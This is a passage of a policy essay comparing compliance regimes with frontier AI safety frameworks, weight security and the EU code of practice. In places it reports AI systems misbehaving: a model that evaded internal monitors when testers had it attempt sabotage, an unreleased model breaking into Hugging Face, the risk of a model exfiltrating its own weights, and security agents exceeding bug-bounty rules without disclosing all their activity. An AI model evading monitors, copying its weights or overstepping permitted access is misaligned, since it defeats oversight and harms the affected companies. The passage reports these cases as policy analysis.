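Davies said in September that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's consultation favoured the pause and some reform. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following federal policy. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Two vendor surveys offer some support for the assessors' concern. In *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, Kovacs (2026) describes contractors who were increasingly sure that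 they complied but less able to prove it. In late October, the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Chemical plants and their 18 standards

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards date from 2007. They were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or sabotaging the sites that held them. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site, according to Mitch and colleagues. CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the programme in its later years. It worked roughly like this:

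1. A site that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical reported it to the government.
2. The government decided whether the site was high-risk. If so, it placed the site in one of four tiers, with stricter expectations in the higher-risk tiers.
3. The site assessed its own weak points and wrote a security plan. The plan had to explain how the site would meet the programme's 18 outcome standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems.
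4. Government staff reviewed the plan and often worked with the site to improve it. A site that could not use a common measure could propose another way to reach the same result.
5. Once the government had approved the plan, inspectors checked that the site was carrying it out.

A warehouse full of fertiliser that thieves could turn into explosives might spend most of its security budget on locks and stock counts. A factory whose computers control a toxic process might instead spend most of its budget on separating its control system from the internet, so a single list of measures would suit one of the two sites badly.

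On cybersecurity, the inspectors reviewed policies, interviewed officials and verified that agreed measures were in place, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. But the guidance behind these checks covered cybersecurity in only seven broadly written pages from May 2009, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020). GAO found that officials had not updated the guidance in more than ten years and had no routine process for reviewing it. The inspectors' cybersecurity training also fell short of recognised practice.

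Outcome standards still rely on guidance that can go out of date. A standard such as "secure your computer systems" may outlast a prescriptive rule as technology changes, but a reviewer needs some idea of what counts as secure. The chemical programme's written guidance on this was a decade old. Meanwhile, attackers had targeted the safety systems of a plant in Saudi Arabia. Nathan Anderson, who directed the GAO review, told Chemistry World that the outdated guidance gave "very little assurance" that facilities were secure.

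There is little evidence that the approved plans made sites safer. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) was meant to update the estimates of the programme's costs and burdens. A count of security measures added during plan review would show that reviewers asked for more, but not how many thefts or intrusions the measures prevented.

The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and CISA could no longer enforce the rules at the roughly 3,300 sites they had covered. It also lost the power to require inspections, which researchers could have used to check whether security at the same sites declined without oversight.

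### Specific rules and strong checks

Contractors and chemical plants make more sense alongside the hospitals and card merchants. This table sorts all four by the type of rule and by who mainly checks it:

| | The organisation itself | A government or outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of controls | Defence contractors; small card merchants | The largest card merchants; contractors under CMMC's suspended phase |
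| Own analysis and plan | Most hospitals | Chemical plants until 2023 |

Contractors and chemical plants differ on both dimensions of the table. If the plants had turned out to be better protected, the reason could have been their tailored plans, the government's inspections or both. It could also have been a difference between the industries, since a chemical company might worry more about a toxic leak than a parts supplier does about stolen drawings.

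Comparing contractors with hospitals is more informative because both mostly checked themselves. Auditors found basic gaps in both industries, even though contractors had a fixed list of safeguards and hospitals relied on their own risk analysis. This suggests that changing the type of rule achieves little without outside checks. The evidence is rough, though, because the hospital auditors read documents while the contractor auditors also examined systems.

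CMMC could have provided an even better comparison, because the same 110 requirements applied before and after outside assessment, but the suspension came too early. The firms that certified before the deadline were probably the best prepared, so comparing them with the rest would mostly show a selection effect.

In the electricity industry, too, the main change was in enforcement. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body, now called NERC, that wrote voluntary reliability standards. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow them. NERC itself asked for stronger powers, and in 2005, two years after a larger blackout, Congress passed a law that made reliability standards enforceable. The industry still develops the standards, but the federal government approves them and companies can face penalties.

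This is evidence that voluntary rules are not enough where one careless company can endanger the whole grid. The evidence would be stronger with compliance rates from before and after the change. Enforcement also cannot make up for gaps in a standard. A 2019 federal review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised best practice.

People also confuse the two variables when they argue about reform. For example, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities responded to the CMMC review by asking for more flexible requirements. Removing the outside assessor does not address that complaint, which is about the rule. The department could let a university protect a shared laboratory in its own way and still send someone to check the result.

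### The cost of oversight

Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-attestation alone is not enough to ensure compliance. Their main examples are the audits of contractors and hospitals, so their conclusion rests partly on the same evidence. The conclusion is still persuasive because self-assessment failed under two very different kinds of rule. The scanners that certified a flawed online shop show that an outside check also has to be competent.

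Regulators can fine firms that fail their checks, withdraw their contracts or licences, or publicise the failures. They mostly reserve these penalties for serious or repeated violations and first give firms time to fix the problem. Contractors who falsely claim to comply also risk a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. But when Summit 7 reviewed its predictions, it had seen no settlements in 2026, despite talk of more than 100 pending cases.

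Outside checks can also cause delays. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, has been so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. Regulators can use automated scans and incident reports to help decide where to send inspectors. The nuclear regulator, for instance, concentrates on plants with recurring or serious problems.

Tailored regimes cost more to oversee because someone with the right expertise has to judge each organisation's analysis. That was manageable, if imperfect, for 3,300 chemical plants. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and its regulator at one point had 60 investigators, with more than 16,000 organisations for each one. Mitch and colleagues think a more tailored approach may be possible for frontier AI because it has far fewer companies. The regulator would still need staff who understand the models well enough to challenge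 a developer's conclusions.

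## AI companies' own safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies mostly reach such conclusions on their own, and no outsider has to agree with them. Their frameworks turn a view of a threat into a safeguard in about five steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them out fairly clearly, and for biological weapons they run roughly like this:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model. In one scenario, a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon.
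2. It sets a capability threshold. A model counts as "High" if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.
3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, on a version that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. Laboratory studies or outside experts can follow.
4. It chooses protections. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security for its weights.
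5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Every step leaves room for judgement. OpenAI uses both test results and "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The safeguards in the appendix are examples, and OpenAI warns against treating them as a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, argues that the framework sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

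### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic went through all of these steps for its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until then, every Anthropic model had run under ASL-2, which Anthropic describes as its baseline. Under ASL-2, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers.

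The threat model was that large numbers of people would get access to a capable model without its safeguards. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Since October 2024, the policy had also required Anthropic to make a positive case that each new model was well short of the threshold.

Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but its policy required them unless the company could rule out the need. On 22 May it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before any model required them because it expected a model to come close to needing them soon.

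Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the new protections included a filter on dangerous content and a limit on outgoing network traffic. Because a model's weights are a very large file, the traffic limit would force a thief to copy them out slowly, with a good chance of being noticed. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024, kept on its update page (Anthropic, 2026), also included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

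Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded every insider working for a state, and also sophisticated insiders acting on their own. The company called this a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that mass misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) than from stolen weights, and that few employees would be able to steal them.

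Anthropic based this argument on a threat model and published it. That is roughly what NIST asks of an agency that drops a control, except that NIST also asks the agency to record the approval of responsible officials. The argument has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online. Large numbers of people would then have an unguarded model, which is the outcome the threat model describes. Having few capable employees makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause.

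The framework deserves credit for pushing Anthropic to adopt stronger protection on uncertain evidence, but the company could still adjust the standard just before it had to meet it. The changelog does not show whether Anthropic could have met the older standard on 22 May.

### Biological misuse in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April. OpenAI's version 2 is a year older, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI still applied its thresholds to a major release in September. On biological and chemical weapons, the three compare as follows:

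| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Help compared with | No date given | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
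| Protections | At least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, vetted access and bug bounties | Misuse safeguards before release; "High" security controls | Safeguards chosen case by case, with a written safety argument; "security level 2+" |
| Higher threshold | Replacing the scarce experts needed to design a novel weapon | Helping an expert to create a novel threat, or doing all the technical work without a person | None |
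| Response | ASL-3 strength, over a wider range of uses | Halt development until suitable safeguards are specified | Not applicable |

The three companies' first thresholds are similar, and all three would respond with filters or similar safeguards plus better security. They differ much more at the higher level. If a model could help a team design a new pathogen, OpenAI would stop development under its framework, at least for a while. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, although it remains free to pause. At this level, Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole, including security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it does not promise to meet that recommendation alone.

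The frameworks also differ on insider threats. Google DeepMind's "2+" level adds measures against them, such as background checks and a dedicated team, whereas in 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The companies' actual practices may differ less than this suggests, since Anthropic's 2024 plans included an insider threat programme.

Differences in risk explain little of this. All three companies offer general-purpose models to the public, and the novice with a biology textbook could use any of them. One company's model may be more capable than another's, but that should affect when the company crosses a threshold, not what it does afterwards. The companies give other reasons. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to carry out a very advanced theft. Anthropic argues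 that one company acting alone can have only a limited effect. Another company could judge either point differently while facing the same danger.

The first threshold is a reasonable candidate for a common minimum because the companies already nearly agree on the danger and on the broad kinds of protection. The higher threshold is less suitable for a fixed list. OpenAI's framework does not specify safeguards for that level, and Anthropic has stopped listing controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid".

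### The assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, December 2025) is the widest comparison. It scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The assessors calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

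| Area | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without new scientific research. A company could appoint a senior risk executive soon, yet the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Cohere scored slightly above the median for having a risk executive because it mentions a related role, though not in detail.

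In risk analysis, by contrast, a company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would still score only 39%. Every company, from Anthropic to Cohere, scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Safeguards against losing control of a model were also weak, and companies tended to describe research directions instead of protections.

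The percentages should be read with some caution, partly because one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the benchmark they used. A benchmark drawn from mature industries will also produce low scores in a young one. The assessors acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they recorded whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks, so Anthropic's 34% applies to an earlier version of its policy.

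A score for a written framework also can't establish what a company does. A developer might have excellent security that its framework never mentions, or it might publish a detailed plan and ignore it, like the health care providers whose template manuals showed no sign of use. A precise framework does at least give outsiders commitments to check.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

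- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend even to models at the "critical" level, and that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The old and new rules are hard to compare directly, since the new version removed the "medium" category and allows OpenAI to release a "high" model once its safeguards are good enough.

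There is a decent case for such a clause. If an unguarded rival model already gives useful help to people planning attacks, they have little reason to struggle with OpenAI's filters. Strict filters would then prevent few attacks and would still turn away legitimate biologists. Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models.

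The objection is that companies could lower their standards together. If three companies' safeguards rated 80, 70 and 40 on some scale, the first two could both drop to just above 40 and still be more protective than the third. If the third later fell to 20, the other two could drop to just above 20. OpenAI's last condition stops it from becoming the worst, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall. The SaferAI assessors raise the same worry about several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

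The first condition is also harder to apply than it looks. A second loosely guarded model adds users and gives attackers an alternative if the first developer later fixes its mistake. The company that wants to release its model decides whether the condition is met, usually with incomplete knowledge of the rival's safeguards.

Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the passage doesn't require it to disclose that it has done so. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also promises that if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay a model that could automate AI research until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise is useful mainly if a company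 is willing to admit that it's ahead.

A mandatory minimum would remove some of the reason for these clauses, because competitors under the same law could not drop their safeguards either, but it would not bind competitors the law doesn't cover.

### Commitments kept, revised and disputed

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a framework slowing a company down. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that this unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

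OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after the large run had restarted. OpenAI released the model two days later.

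A company that kept its framework only for show would probably not have taken such expensive steps. But the framework was not the only cause. The two-week pause came soon after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework's text. At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This is consistent with the text if those controls amounted to a Critical standard, which was for OpenAI to judge. OpenAI had also written in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out that level, OpenAI was still planning the update.

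OpenAI based its decision about the remaining risk on its safeguards rather than on a rival's conduct. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other filters are supposed to catch the requests it doesn't refuse. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI judged the risk low enough for release, and its framework did not require an outsider to agree.

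An earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards a High rating required against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the developer or hiding abilities. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it needed these safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

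The framework's wording partly supports both sides. Its column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity, without mentioning autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural to me.

but OpenAI's is defensible, and a rule that supports both readings is a poor basis for holding a company to account.

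In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, experts asked in Fortune (2026) whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It has since required monitoring for all such runs of its stronger models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion.

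Anthropic's largest revision came in February 2026. It had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with both a plan the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic attributed the change to the collective problem behind the rival clauses. In August, it told Axios that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

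Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework weakened the most important promise but increased disclosure. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information.

Anthropic has kept some specific promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model that followed, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It has also admitted small failures. In 2024 it said it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may be true, but a merchant that accepts card payments and misses a required quarterly scan cannot change the requirement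 to every six months.

Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version raised its security standard for misuse risks and added a lower threshold for biological harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, assesses both changes favourably but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

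Most of this record comes from the companies themselves, so it omits undisclosed failures. Anthropic now commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

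## Model weight security and the European code of practice

Each of these companies also decides for itself which thieves it should be able to stop from stealing its models' weights. If it decides badly, much of the harm may fall on other people. The European Union has responded by combining the company's own risk analysis with a list of security measures.

### How weight theft harms outsiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and can run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture but may be able to infer it from the weights.

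The developer's filters and account bans run on its own servers, so they do not protect anyone from a stolen copy of the model. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the weights end up online, the developer cannot get them back. According to RAND, one leading model has leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second has too.

Because outsiders bear so much of the harm, a company can analyse its own risk correctly and still choose too little security. Suppose a hypothetical upgrade costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The upgrade would save the developer an expected $20 million a year, less than the upgrade costs, but it would save everyone else an expected $200 million. A developer that counts harm to the public, as the safety frameworks promise,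 would buy the upgrade, but it would be paying mostly for other people's benefit.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale grades security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation, and the measures are typical examples:

| Level | Attacker | Resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular updates |
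| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or existing access | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency, in a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even in use |
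| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data |

RAND based the scale on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery of staff and military takeover. The experts helped rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the attackers had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it counters. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

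The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two stronger ones, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, break-ins and compromised suppliers. A regulator could therefore write a list of measures against criminals with some confidence, but a list meant to stop a foreign intelligence service would rest on guesses that the experts dispute. RAND warns that its ratings may be too low for such services, since most of their operations never become public.

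The weights can take up terabytes, so a traffic limit like Anthropic's can greatly slow a thief. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. But a developer that serves customers online cannot cut the connection altogether, so it has to prevent the weights from leaving while still sending out the model's answers.

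Companies and regulators have since drawn on the scale. Google DeepMind's "security level 2+" builds on the scale's second level, and the European code cites the RAND report as relevant guidance. The level each company has reached is harder to establish. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no company had stated this publicly.

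### The European code as a hybrid

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which takes a developer through these steps:

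1. Identify the risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators must also test it, unless it is no riskier than an accepted model or the developer cannot find qualified ones.
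3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using the developer's own criteria. For the four fixed risks, these must include measurable tiers of capability. The developer must also leave a safety margin.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report justifying the decision before putting the model on the market.

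The European code of practice relies mostly on tailored risk analysis. A developer must "describe and justify" how it decides that a risk is acceptable, but the code sets no maximum level of risk. It lists safeguards against misuse, such as filters and refusals, only as examples.

Security is different. The developer sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop, and must then apply 25 listed measures or equivalent ones:

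| Area | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login; regular patching |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every device that stores a copy; encryption |
| Software with access to the weights | 4 | Security reviews; limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | 4 | Background checks; sandboxes around models |
| Assurance | 7 | Simulated attacks; software that detects intruders on every device |

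Some of the code's 25 security measures are precise. Encryption must be at least 256-bit, and developers must review access to the weights at least every six months. Other measures are looser than their equivalents elsewhere. For example, the code requires regular patching but, unlike the payment card standard, sets no deadline. Five measures, including those on outside security reviews and simulated attacks, contain the words "as appropriate". Developers may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

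### Attackers covered by the minimum

The Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". So every signatory has to plan for outside criminals and its own staff, but for a foreign state only if it expects one to attack, given its models' current and future capabilities. The insider measures also cover theft or sabotage "carried out by models", so a developer must guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

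The code does not state how capable these attackers are, so a developer could name both groups in its goal and still assume fairly weak versions of them. A lone amateur and a crime syndicate are both non-state threats, for example, but RAND places them two levels apart. The listed measures limit the effect of assuming weak attackers, because the code requires background checks and a register of copies whatever the developer assumes.

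A developer has no security duties under the code for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense for misuse, since a thief would gain little from stealing something worse than a free model. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at a specific task such as designing viruses, and the code gives no method for comparing such models. The developer may also be training a stronger model on the same network, and an intruder could already have access to that network by the time the stronger model overtakes the free ones and the duties begin.

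### Replacing a listed measure

The code lists storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip attached to a computer. A developer might want to depart from this rule and keep all its keys in a few central, tamper-resistant devices, because it moves its models between thousands of servers.

The code allows this kind of compensating control. A signatory that departs from the list must use "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". Here the objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in storage and in transit. The developer would have to show how its central devices prevent a thief from obtaining the keys, and how its security as a whole meets its Security Goal. It would not have to prove that the listed measure was impossible. The code gives a company's organisation and existing infrastructure only as examples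 of possible reasons for a change.

The developer puts this justification in its report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market, but nobody has to approve the substitute first. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can dispute the substitute afterwards, and the Commission can then use its legal powers. By contrast, an assessor has to validate a card merchant's substitute before the merchant can pass.

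The report's timing is a weakness because a model's weights are worth stealing during training and internal use, possibly months before the report is due. If the central devices are badly configured, the AI Office may learn of the substitution only after someone has had plenty of time to exploit the misconfiguration. Requiring developers to give notice before they make the change would fix this while leaving them free to choose.

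### Signatories and enforcement

The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

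Signing the code can matter even for a company like Mistral AI, which had no public safety framework at the end of 2025. Under the code, a developer of a model with systemic risk must give the AI Office its full, unredacted framework. It must publish only a summary, and only where that helps reduce risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers bring the voluntary code closer to regulation, because a developer that ignores it has to defend its own approach to a regulator that can punish it.

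The AI Office's ability to judge these defences depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit, or roughly 7 to 20 per company, far more per company than the American health regulator has ever had. But the Act presumes systemic risk above a fixed amount of training computation, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They also wanted a review about every two years, so that the list would not become outdated the way the guidance for chemical plants did.

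### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The agents worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. They exploited flaws in software that Anthropic bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and administration.

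The two companies agree on the route but not on its importance:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 12 hours to find a way in | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| Reach | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems; no weights, source code or customer conversations |
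| Conduct | Accessed as little data as possible | Broke some programme rules and did not disclose all its activity |
| Meaning | Ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies | Cathedral overstated the national security implications |

The two accounts of the timing may both be true if Cathedral counted only the successful route. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic told reporters its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

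Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, while Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. Chowdhary (2026) points out in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that outsiders cannot check much because neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

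Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that every company finds this difficult. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports these comments and adds that the exposed data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

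Anthropic's protection of its weights may have worked, but if Cathedral really limited itself to the minimum, it may never have tried to reach the weights. Internal messages could still help a more determined attacker work out who has access to the weights and how to deceive those people.

### Common controls over suppliers

None of the European code's 25 measures requires a developer to vet its software suppliers. The closest is a security review of software that can access the weights, which would not normally cover a sales tool. The omission is surprising because RAND had already listed attacks through suppliers, including the services a company uses, as one of its nine categories of attack.

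Some of the listed measures probably did help. The code requires software that detects intruders, a team that responds to its alerts, and bug bounties where appropriate. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity, and Cathedral was taking part in a bug bounty programme when it found the flaws.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more directly relevant. It is voluntary, but the government intended it as the basis for a global standard with baseline requirements. Under the code, developers that work with an external provider "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" and should make sure that the provider follows the code too.

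Due diligence alone might not have stopped Cathedral. A supplier can answer a security questionnaire honestly and still have a flaw it doesn't know about. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. That suggests no fix was in place when the agents got in, so a patching deadline for Anthropic might not have helped either.

A better minimum would limit the damage from a flawed tool. Every developer could keep a list of its outside software and what each product can access, restrict each product to the access it needs, and watch for unusual activity. Then a flaw in a recruitment tool might expose salaries but not messages about unreleased models. We can't tell whether these steps would have contained Cathedral, because how its agents moved from one system to another is not public. But none of the steps depends on a developer's threat model,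 and every large company buys business software.

Anthropic also had earlier trouble with outside providers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how outsiders gained access to a restricted model and attributes this partly to weaknesses in third-party tools. Two cases at one company do not establish how common the problem is, but they make it harder to treat supplier security as a minor part of protecting a model.

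### A common floor and tailoring by attacker

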